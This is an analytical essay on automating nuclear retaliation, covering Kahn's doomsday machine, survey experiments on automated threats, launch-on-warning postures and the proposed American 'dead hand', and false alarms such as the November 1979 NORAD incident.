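Suppose that X and Y are both 20 and that a is 0.1. With t at 5 per cent, the threat is just strong enough to work, the accident risk is 0.5 per cent, and the threatener's expected payoff is about 0.9. With t at 100 per cent, the accident risk is 10 per cent and the expected payoff is −1.1, which is worse than making no threat.

A supporter of automatic launch could reject the assumption of proportional risk, because a machine with very reliable sensors might retaliate almost without fail and almost never fire by mistake. But the same sensors would improve a human decision, and a person can sometimes notice an error that the sensors missed. The supporter would also have to show that r is currently too low. Schelling's result holds only if the enemy estimates t correctly, and a government that worries about being underestimated may want an r well above the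 minimum.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea of a perfectly certain threat to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), part of which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life, bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer. The computer would monitor hundreds of sensors around the country and trigger the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil. Such an attack would be certain to kill the attacker's whole population. Coding errors aside, the machine seemed to Kahn the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack.

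Kahn then extended the idea to lesser offences. A Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would have a computer well informed about world affairs and a published list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and any violation would end the world. He pointed out that the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, since each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine. He also described a Homicide Pact Machine, which would destroy only the two warring countries and is the closest of the three to an automatic second strike.

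Kahn rejected these machines, although his critics have often taken him for an advocate. He accepted that a doomsday machine would give deterrence the best possible chance of working. His main objection was that deterrence could still fail, and the machine would then kill "too many people" and kill them "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He also objected to replacing the computer with human controllers, because no government would want to spend billions of dollars to give a few people that much power over the world. He thought most leaders, if they had to choose, would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or even make concessions amounting to surrender, than build the machine.

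Herman Kahn thought the Homicide Pact had the same faults as the Doomsday Machine in a milder form. He observed that policymakers found it less bizarre because they would be killed by the enemy's weapons rather than their own, and he considered this tolerance dangerous.

In an article published the same year, Kahn also argued that a threat of mutual homicide in response to anything less than a direct attack would not convince enemies or allies, even if the government meant it, and particularly if the provocation was ambiguous. He was thinking of a gradual Soviet squeeze on Berlin, in which no single step would have seemed worth a nuclear war. But he was writing about threats that a government would have to carry out itself, and the argument is weaker if the machine is already running and its trigger is precise.

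Kahn predicted that neither superpower would build a doomsday machine, partly because both had too much to lose. He was about half right, since neither built one but the Soviet Union did build Perimeter, which would have used ordinary nuclear weapons and kept a few officers in the launch chain.

### Setting accidents against deliberate attacks

A numerical example illustrates Kahn's objection. Suppose that in a severe crisis there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the enemy deliberately attacks, and that an automatic system would cut this to 0.1 per cent by making retaliation certain. Suppose also that the system adds a 0.3 per cent chance of launching by accident. The total risk of nuclear war falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, so the system is worth having. If the added accident risk is 0.5 per cent, the total rises to 0.6 per cent, and the country is safer without the system. The system lowers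 the total risk only if the accident risk it adds is below 0.4 per cent, the amount by which it reduces the risk of deliberate attack.

| Illustrative risk in one crisis | No automatic system | Automatic system, fewer accidents | Automatic system, more accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Accidental launch added by the system | 0 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Total | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

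A country that left the system on between crises would do worse. Even if the accident risk were only 0.01 per cent a month, ten years of operation would add about 1.2 percentage points of risk. With one severe crisis in those ten years, the gain in deterrence would still be 0.4 points, a third of the added risk. On these figures, a system that leaders switch on only during a crisis would be better, as Soviet leaders would have done with Perimeter, though switching it on might alarm the other side.

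Comparing the totals also treats every nuclear war as equally bad, which leaves out Kahn's point about what happens when deterrence fails. Without the machine, a leader who had suffered an attack might decide not to retaliate. If that happened half the time, the chance of a war in which both countries suffer nuclear attack would be 0.25 per cent. With the machine, every deliberate attack brings retaliation, and an accidental launch would probably bring a reply as well, so the chance of such a war would be about 0.4 per cent even in the favourable case. The machine would make nuclear war less likely overall but make the worst kind more likely. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much worse one thinks it is for two countries to be destroyed than one, and leaders thinking only of their own population might accept it.

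Nobody knows the real values. The accident rate depends on sensors, software and procedures, and researchers can at least study it through past false alarms. The drop from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent depends on whether an enemy would believe in the machine and change its behaviour as a result.

### Experiments on British voters and MPs

No government has openly used an automatic launch system to coerce another in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested the idea with survey experiments. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

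The experiments used three versions of this warning. The ambiguous version adds only that Russian radars and satellites could detect a NATO attack, and does not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit version, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack, and keeps the final decision. In the automated version, he makes the same threat but announces that an artificial intelligence system will launch without his approval if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both nuclear versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated one they also confirm that the system is on.

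The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. All of them read the ambiguous threat first, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier draft that gives that threat more space. About half then read the explicit threat and half the automated one. After each threat, they estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said whether Britain should cross it.

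Mentioning nuclear weapons had a large effect on its own. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not, compared with 56 per cent after a nuclear threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

People who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the human-controlled one. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the red line, at 20 per cent against 10.9 per cent. Yet between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents still supported crossing it, which Schwartz and Horowitz attribute to Britain's treaty obligation and a belief that Putin was bluffing.

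The public also rated the risk of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher with automation. This is partly an advantage for a country that wants to frighten its opponent, since Schelling's driver relies on the same kind of fear. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to have political drawbacks, making people see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and oppose giving up British nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of these, probably because an ordinary nuclear threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit.

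A repeat of the experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. People still found the automated threat more credible. The difference in their willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

The third study tested the milder wording on 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024. Because the group was small, every MP read both nuclear threats, in random order.

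| Average response of 117 MPs | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, human-controlled | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated (p ≈ 0.02), although automation did not make the threat more believable to them or significantly raise their estimate of the accident risk. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred the safer course. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could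 blame an unprecedented machine.

Both explanations are plausible, but the finding may be fragile. Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people, and the difference on the seven-point scale was only 0.18. The MPs' willingness to back down also changed without any change in the belief that was supposed to cause it. The second public study had the opposite weakness, confirming the effect on belief but not on willingness to back down. The most consistent finding is that automation makes a nuclear threat more believable to ordinary British people.

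### What a survey can and cannot show

Because the public studies randomly assigned respondents to groups that differed only in which threat they read, the 12-point gap in the first study can be attributed to the wording. It is much harder to say what the gap would mean in a real crisis, because respondents read a few paragraphs and tick a box, with no casualties, allies or intelligence briefings to think about. Most MPs would also have no direct part in the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which political elites mostly reacted as the public did, but the MPs in their own study reacted differently from the public on the central question.

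The scenario also gave automation an advantage that it would rarely have in practice, because respondents knew from two intelligence services that the system was on. Even so, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39 per cent in the automated version, when it should be close to 100 per cent if the machine will fire once it detects a NATO attack, as the scenario states. Many respondents must have doubted the scenario, or assumed that the machine might fail or that Putin would turn it off. If people remain this sceptical when told that the machine is real, an announcement from Moscow alone would presumably affect their estimates less.

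Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, found that sympathetic public opinion strongly influences how credible another country's nuclear threats appear. A government may therefore be able to make its threats more believable without handing any control to a machine.

The biggest limitation is that the experiments tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest. Automatic retaliation is a threat to answer a nuclear attack, which people already find much easier to believe from a human leader than a threat of first use. The 12-point gain therefore cannot simply be added to r in the deterrence condition. Schwartz and Horowitz leave this case for future research but think automation might also help countries whose forces or leaders might not survive a first strike.

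### An off-switch weakens the commitment

An automatic system commits a leader to retaliate only if he cannot switch it off. Schelling observed that having a way out weakens a commitment. In his example, a house buyer bets a third person that he won't pay more than a certain price, but the seller can offer that person money to release the buyer. An enemy facing an automatic system could similarly offer its owner a deal to switch it off, or wait for him to lose his nerve.

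This is a serious problem for a threat like the one in the Estonian scenario, in which Putin is alive and in touch with his forces throughout. It may partly explain why the MPs found the automated threat no more credible, since their version left open whether he could overrule the computer. But the public in the second study read the same wording and found the threat more credible.

The objection is much weaker for retaliation after a decapitation strike, because the enemy has killed the people who could have switched the system off. A leader can therefore keep full control while he lives and still leave behind a threat that nobody can withdraw. But the system adds nothing against an attacker who spares the leadership, destroys part of the country and offers terms. The leaders would then have strong reason to switch the system off and negotiate, so the threat would be only as credible as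 their own willingness to retaliate.

Removing the switch would solve this problem, but no error could then be corrected, and the Soviet planners of Perimeter refused to accept that.

### A secret machine, and a machine that does not exist

A commitment works only if the other side knows about it, as Schelling stressed, so Perimeter's secrecy weakened it as a deterrent. Announcing the system would have made the threat known without proving it was real. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that no state is likely to show an enemy its source code, which might reveal a weakness. Schelling had already noted that, in general, evidence that a weapon works may also help the enemy defeat it. For an automatic retaliation system, such evidence would include where the sensors are and what sets them off.

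If an automatic system brings an advantage, a government also has a reason to pretend to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could make the claim believable by publicly staking his reputation on it, and that an enemy might find support for it through spies or intercepted messages. The claim would also be more believable from a country losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his generals. They argue that even a partly believed claim might be enough.

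The deterrence condition supports them, at least for direct attack. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that human leaders would retaliate and a 5 per cent chance that a working machine would do it for them. Then r is about 7 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02). The threshold is 5 per cent when L is 20 times G, so a small suspicion that such a machine exists is enough to deter the attack.

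But this argument undermines the case for building the machine. If suspecting that the machine exists is enough to deter an enemy, a bluff works nearly as well, without the risk that the machine launches by accident. The enemy can work this out and discount the claim, and a government caught bluffing would have more trouble making its next threat believable. Still, a government that seeks only deterrence might do best to be vague about a system it has not built.

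### An aggressor can use the same device

An automatic threat need not be defensive. Schelling's house buyer gains from his bet because he moves first, and the seller could have made a bet of his own. Schelling also considered two people bargaining by letter who each sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. They are stuck with incompatible positions, and there is no sale. Two automatic launch systems with conflicting red lines would be stuck in the same way, but the result would be nuclear war. Kahn's two published lists have the same problem. Because the advantage goes to whoever commits first, each side has a reason to commit quickly.

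Kahn expected satisfied powers to avoid such devices. Schwartz and Horowitz think the states most likely to be tempted are those that fear decapitation, have weaker conventional forces or are losing on the battlefield. They advise NATO countries not to respond by automating their own launch decisions, because they consider the shifts of 9 to 13 points in their studies "meaningful but modest" and the risks far larger. They recommend that nuclear-armed states protect their second-strike forces instead, which raises r without adding a machine that could fire by mistake.

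An aggressor may gain more from automation than a defender. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, the political scientists whose work Schwartz and Horowitz set out to test, concluded that nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes a leader would start a nuclear war for the sake of a conquest. A defender's threat to answer a nuclear attack does not have this problem. If automation makes threats more believable, it helps most when a threat is hard to believe, as when a country threatens nuclear war to keep what it has seized.

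## Short warning times and the proposal for an American "dead hand"

In the United States, the main argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that an attack could destroy the silo missiles, or cut the president off from the nuclear forces, before anybody had given an order. The same concern has led some states to prepare to launch on warning.

### Why a state might launch on warning

A state that launches on warning fires its silo missiles before they can be destroyed, and its leaders give the order while the command posts and telephones still work. The option may also deter an attack because, as Cheng (2025) points out in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, an attacker hoping to disarm its enemy would be less confident of escaping massive retaliation. She adds that the United States keeps its missiles ready at all times partly because putting them back on alert during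 a crisis could itself be destabilising.

The US silo missiles carry at most an eighth of the country's warheads, so losing them would be a limited loss, though bombers on the ground and submarines in port would be at risk too. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* counts 450 silos, with one warhead on each missile, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, puts the American total at about 3,700 warheads. An article from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that the silos, spread over five states, would use up many of an attacker's warheads. Aiming two at each silo to allow for failures would take 900. The article offers this as a reason to keep the silos, but it is also a reason not to rush a launch, since an enemy that had used 900 warheads on them would still face the submarines at sea.

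A smaller nuclear power has more to fear from a first strike. CNAS suggests that China may not yet believe it could absorb one by the United States and still retaliate, which could push its leaders to use their nuclear weapons early in a war. Launch on warning therefore offers the most to states with small, exposed arsenals, although the United States, which needs it less, has kept the option for decades. But it requires leaders to decide within minutes from sensor reports alone, and they may not know whether the incoming missiles carry nuclear warheads.

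### American, Russian and Chinese postures

The American military calls its own option launch under attack and distinguishes it from launch on warning, though Cheng treats the two together for simplicity. Presidents can decline it, and in 2022 the Biden administration confirmed that they need not rely on it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*.

The Trump administration has not published a formal posture review of its own. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan one and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was very good (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*). By August, however, the Pentagon was working on a nuclear strategy review, which the Arms Control Association (2026) expected to give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. Admiral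 Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed, but that the department wanted to give the president more options and more "decision space" (Breaking Defense, 2026). These plans concern which weapons a president could use rather than how quickly. They also reflect a fear that a regional war might escalate, which one Pentagon official rated above the fear of a mass attack on the United States, the scenario launch under attack is meant for.

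Russia's published doctrine allows a launch on reliable data that missiles are on their way, and the Institute of Chinese Studies (2020), an Indian research centre, treats launch on warning as part of both the Russian and the American postures. Podvig's history gives reason to doubt that Russia would depend on launch on warning, because Soviet planning favoured waiting. The Atlantic Council quotes an American commission's view that Russia uses its long-range nuclear forces to deter a large American response while it escalates to limited nuclear use in a regional war. To deter that response, the forces must look certain to survive or to launch in time. Russia can claim either, because it has early-warning sensors, and Perimeter in case it waits.

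China is changing the most. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it used to store nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. A few extra minutes of warning were of little use to a country that would retaliate only after an attack had landed. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes a Chinese effort to build an "early warning counterstrike" capability, similar to launch on warning. China probably added two satellites with infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. Such satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and large ground radars can then confirm the alert. In December 2024 Chinese forces launched several ICBMs in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require. China has also probably put missiles into more than 100 new silos.

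Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for a Pentagon agency, agree that China has the sensors, alerted missiles and command structure for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, but conclude that it does not appear to have adopted one yet. Kristensen et al. (2026) support their caution by estimating that only about 34 Chinese warheads may be on missiles, though they stress how uncertain that figure is. If it is roughly right, most of the missiles in the new silos have no warheads in peacetime, and China would need time in a crisis to fit warheads before it could launch many of them on warning.

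Even then, the leaders would have little time. According to Defence24's *Launch on warning*, Chinese reports put the radars' range at about 4,000 kilometres, which a warhead travelling seven kilometres a second covers in under ten minutes. If sending the order and launching took five minutes, as on Blair's American timeline, a leader who insisted on radar confirmation would have less than five minutes to decide. Defence24 adds that the system has only about three satellites, so losing one could blind the whole system.

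China might save time by skipping separate confirmation of an attack by satellites and radars. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably does not require this confirmation, known as dual phenomenology, though they can't be sure because they infer the policy from technical journals. Chinese military researchers want software that combines the readings of several sensors into one verdict. This is faster and can compensate for a single sensor's errors, but an officer who sees only the combined verdict may be unable to tell whether satellites and radars both detected the missiles or one strong signal produced most of the score. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate the retaliation itself. Cheng expects Xi Jinping to keep the decision to himself, since he has repeatedly purged the commanders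 of his missile forces and is unlikely to give them authority in advance.

China does not officially acknowledge the new posture, and its experts have disagreed about whether it would break the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 edition of a Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, held that launching before enemy warheads explode would not break the promise. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would break it, and he called on all nuclear states to abandon the practice.

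### Six minutes and four options

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks, argued that the American command system might soon be too slow for any president to use, a problem they called attack-time compression. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles had long since cut this to half an hour or less. Russia and China were building fast or hard-to-detect weapons that would leave even less time. A hypersonic cruise missile flies under power at five times the speed of sound, and Lowther and McGiffin quoted a RAND engineer who thought it might strike within six minutes of launch. An attacker might also send stealthy, low-flying cruise missiles ahead of its main attack to destroy parts of the command system.

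They also used six minutes to mean the most time a president might have to make a decision, a limit Reagan had complained about. A six-minute flight would be much worse, because on Blair's timeline the steps before the president starts to deliberate take about ten minutes. But at five times the speed of sound, a missile covers only about 550 kilometres in six minutes. Fired from a ship or submarine off the coast, it could hit Washington but not the silos, which are further inland. Such a missile would therefore threaten the leaders and their communications.

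They wrote that the United States had three conventional options. First, it could build a second-strike force able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by moving ICBMs from silos onto roads and railways. That would mean accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership and a radical change to a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. Second, it could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. They described such pre-emption as contrary to American values but perhaps preferable to the destruction of American society. Third, it could put its own missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders would be equally short of time and would agree to arms control. They believed that such pressure had produced the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, but conceded that an arms race would follow if one power refused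 to take part.

Pre-emption and equal pressure would probably weaken crisis stability, because both would push the other side to fire early, perhaps on a false alarm. A robust second strike would not have this effect. Its drawbacks are large, but they mostly arise if deterrence fails.

The last option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would choose the responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would assess the incoming attack itself and would not have to wait for nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that such a system could hardly learn from experience, since nobody can practise nuclear war thousands of times as a computer can practise the game Go. They wrote that their main concern was the shortage of time rather than the country's choice of remedy.

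### The design of 2024

Five years later the two men published a more detailed plan, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks. Soon after the election, in peacetime, the president would go through a comprehensive set of enemy first-strike scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system.

Algorithms would then take over particular tasks in the warning process, such as deciding whether an infrared signal comes from an ICBM. Several algorithms of different design would perform each task, and a person would have to step in unless they all agreed. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. They rule out having a general AI make the top-level decision, which would instead come from the president's list.

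In manual mode, the system would only help people decide. It would process warning data faster than the current system and, once the emergency call had begun, show the president the response closest to the one chosen in peacetime. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest response on the list and authorise the launch itself. In a nuclear crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy that any strike would now bring an automatic response. Lowther and McGiffin hope this would deter the enemy.

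Differently designed algorithms can still make the same mistake if they read the same satellite, so requiring them all to agree gives less protection than it seems to. The two men want to keep dual phenomenology, which would help. The rule also makes the response less certain. If each of three algorithms recognised a real attack 95 per cent of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would agree only 86 per cent of the time (0.95 cubed). Otherwise the decision would return to a person, who would have no time to make it if the argument for automation is right.

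### Does retaliation have to be fast?

Most critics replied that the United States does not need the speed of an automated response. Horowitz told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that a country with a secure second strike can probably cope with less warning time, "because you always have the ability to retaliate". Submarines at sea do not become more vulnerable if the president takes an hour to decide.

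O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, also argued in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that Russia's new weapons had changed little. Avangard, a glider that a rocket releases to fly through the atmosphere, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ICBM warhead, so it gives the president more time. Its flight path makes the target hard to predict, but the president would still know roughly how many weapons were coming. It also flies lower, so ground radars would detect it later, which O'Brien does not mention. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could destroy ports and submarine bases but not the submarines already at sea. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington with little warning, but they could do so during the Cold War too. O'Brien thinks Russia built these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, which is how Vladimir Putin described them.

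In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) argued that the new weapons posed a substantial threat to the forces and communications needed for a second strike. He and McGiffin also pointed out that a second strike comes only after a first strike has happened. But an automatic launch would not stop warheads already in flight either, and the submarines already deter such an attack.

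Some opponents of automation accept that the worry has some basis. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay against the proposal, concedes that the decision window has shrunk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, a general who has written on military AI, warns that an enemy able to locate submerged submarines reliably with the help of AI could erode confidence in assured retaliation. The main reply to Lowther and McGiffin would then be much weaker. But a country whose submarines were becoming easy to find would do better to protect them than to launch everything within minutes.

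### Can the order still get out?

Lowther answers the critics by raising a different danger, that both the peacetime communications network and the thinner one built to survive an attack could fail before leaders had assessed the attack, chosen a response and sent the order. The submarines would then survive but might receive no order. He is arguing that the ability to order retaliation must survive, which is separate from the claim that retaliation must be fast, because speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for that ability to survive.

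A machine that decides in seconds would help if sensors detected the attack and communication links survived long enough to carry the order. It would not repair a broken link or protect a radio station. It also could not react to an attack that no sensor had detected, which is the danger from stealthy cruise missiles. A faster decision helps against fast weapons but not hidden ones, although Lowther and McGiffin treat both as one problem of compressed time.

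O'Brien also argues that during a conventional war, the enemy would probably attack the satellites and communications that carry warning data, and might feed them false information. If the machine treated lost data as a sign of nuclear attack, it could start a nuclear war in response to a conventional strike. O'Brien asks how, if it tolerated the losses, it would do any better than the people it was meant to replace.

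A system that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, would not need to detect the attack beforehand. The American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin propose would, in automatic mode, respond to inbound weapons, so it would launch during the minutes in which Perimeter would have allowed a leader to wait. They write that it would serve a similar purpose to Perimeter, which they think gave Soviet leaders the confidence to ride out a first strike, but their design would not give American leaders that confidence.

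| What the attack threatens | Machine that launches on warning | Machine that waits for explosions | Remedies without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Helps if sensors see the attack | Does not help | Mobile missiles, reliance on submarines |
| The president's life | Helps if sensors see the attack | Helps | Successors, predelegation, sealed letters |
| Links to the forces | Helps if the order goes out first | Helps if its own transmitters survive | Airborne command posts, spare links |

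Silo missiles are the only item in the table that requires a fast response, and they are the item the United States could most easily do without. To protect against the loss of the president or the communication links, O'Brien lists cheaper and better-understood remedies, such as mobile command posts, redundant equipment, British-style letters of last resort and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that these measures may also fail and that a machine would add another layer, but unlike a spare radio link, the machine could start a war by mistake.

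### Responses chosen in advance

The attack that comes may not be on the peacetime list. Suppose the scenarios varied only by attacker (three possibilities), size (four), type of target (four), whether allies had already suffered nuclear strikes (two) and whether a conventional war was under way (two). That would make 192 combinations, which a president could go through in 32 hours at ten minutes each. But the list would still leave out whatever nobody had thought of, such as a coup in the enemy capital an hour before the attack or a message offering a ceasefire. The machine would choose the closest match, which might resemble the attack on radar but differ from it politically.

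Lowther and McGiffin concede that a president might refuse to commit to responses in advance, but they argue that the present arrangement is worse. Presidents do not take part in the regular exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time during a real attack, under extreme stress and with less than ten minutes to make it. Planners have also prepared the existing options beforehand, so a president under attack would already be choosing from a list. But the president would still make that choice during the attack, with the latest information, and automatic mode would take it away.

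Manual mode would leave the choice to the president, which is close to what O'Brien accepts, since he wants AI to aid decisions without making them. Its weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Field describes a study of pilots who had told researchers they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards reported supporting evidence that had not existed. A president shown one recommended response that he or she had approved earlier might find it just as hard to question.

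Horowitz also objects that, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, designers would have to train early-warning algorithms entirely on simulated attacks. Lowther and McGiffin answer that the present system already collects abundant data. They are probably right about recognising rocket launches, since satellites have detected many tests and space launches. Recognising an attack is harder, because it depends on intentions and there are no real examples to learn from. Lowther adds that critics expect AI to be perfect when people are not, and that layers of security, rather than faultless individuals, have prevented nuclear mistakes so far. But that argument favours keeping the president as one of those layers, and automatic mode would remove that layer.

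The most useful part of the proposal is advance planning by the president, which does not require automation. A president could work through the scenarios in peacetime, take part in exercises and record provisional choices for the officers who would brief him or her in an emergency. This would save some of the time that Lowther and McGiffin worry a president would lack, and the president could still decide to wait.

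## What a false alarm does to an automatic launch rule

The safety of the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would depend on how often warning systems report attacks that are not happening. Historians know enough about four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 to work out what an automatic rule would have done in each. A launch-on-warning rule would launch missiles on the warning alone, while a Perimeter-type rule, once switched on, would also require nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leaders.

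### How American officers sorted their alarms

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that satellites looking for the heat of rocket engines also reported natural phenomena with similar infrared signatures, because they had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch. Officers at the main command posts sorted these detections in conference calls. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats.

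If the threat seemed possible, they convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This happened four times between January 1979 and June 1980. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile off Oregon. William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. He later wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. The other two conferences followed the computer failures described below. A missile attack conference, the highest level, would have included the president, but nobody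 had ever convened one.

In practice, dual phenomenology depended on officers comparing displays. The satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, a reserve post in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and ICBMs. NORAD also sent the other three posts its analysis of the data from all the sensors, which their officers could check against the satellite and Pave Paws data. The radars that watched for ICBMs reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had to trust NORAD's messages about what those radars detected.

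### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the usual explanation, that somebody had loaded a training tape into a live computer, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

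Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, recorded in his memoirs the account of that night he heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Odom telephoned Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States would have to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

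NORAD's officers told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. If so, their doubts took some time to reach the White House. The test data ran for three minutes, but NORAD took eight minutes to judge with confidence that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. On Blair's timeline, warning teams have about four minutes to make that judgement.

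The officers had raw sensor data and knowledge of the political situation, both of which the display lacked. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that the raw satellite data, which officials checked as standard procedure, showed no launches. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) adds that the radar sites had seen nothing either, and that relations with Moscow were calm enough to make officers sceptical. Within months the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse.

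A launch-on-warning machine connected to NORAD's display would have fired, because the screens at every command post showed the same enormous attack. A machine that took its data directly from the satellites and radars would not have fired. But engineers would have to test that machine too, by feeding it simulated satellite and radar data showing a convincing attack. If that test data reached the live system, both kinds of sensor would seem to confirm the attack.

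A Perimeter-type rule would not have triggered a launch, because no warhead had exploded and the leaders could still be reached. This assumes that the system relies on its own instruments. According to the GAO, NORAD's computers also handled reports of nuclear explosions. If the system took its information from those computers, a simulation that included the first impacts could have met the explosion condition as well.

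### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May a screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and a count of 9,000 briefly appeared at the reserve post in Maryland, but nobody convened a conference.

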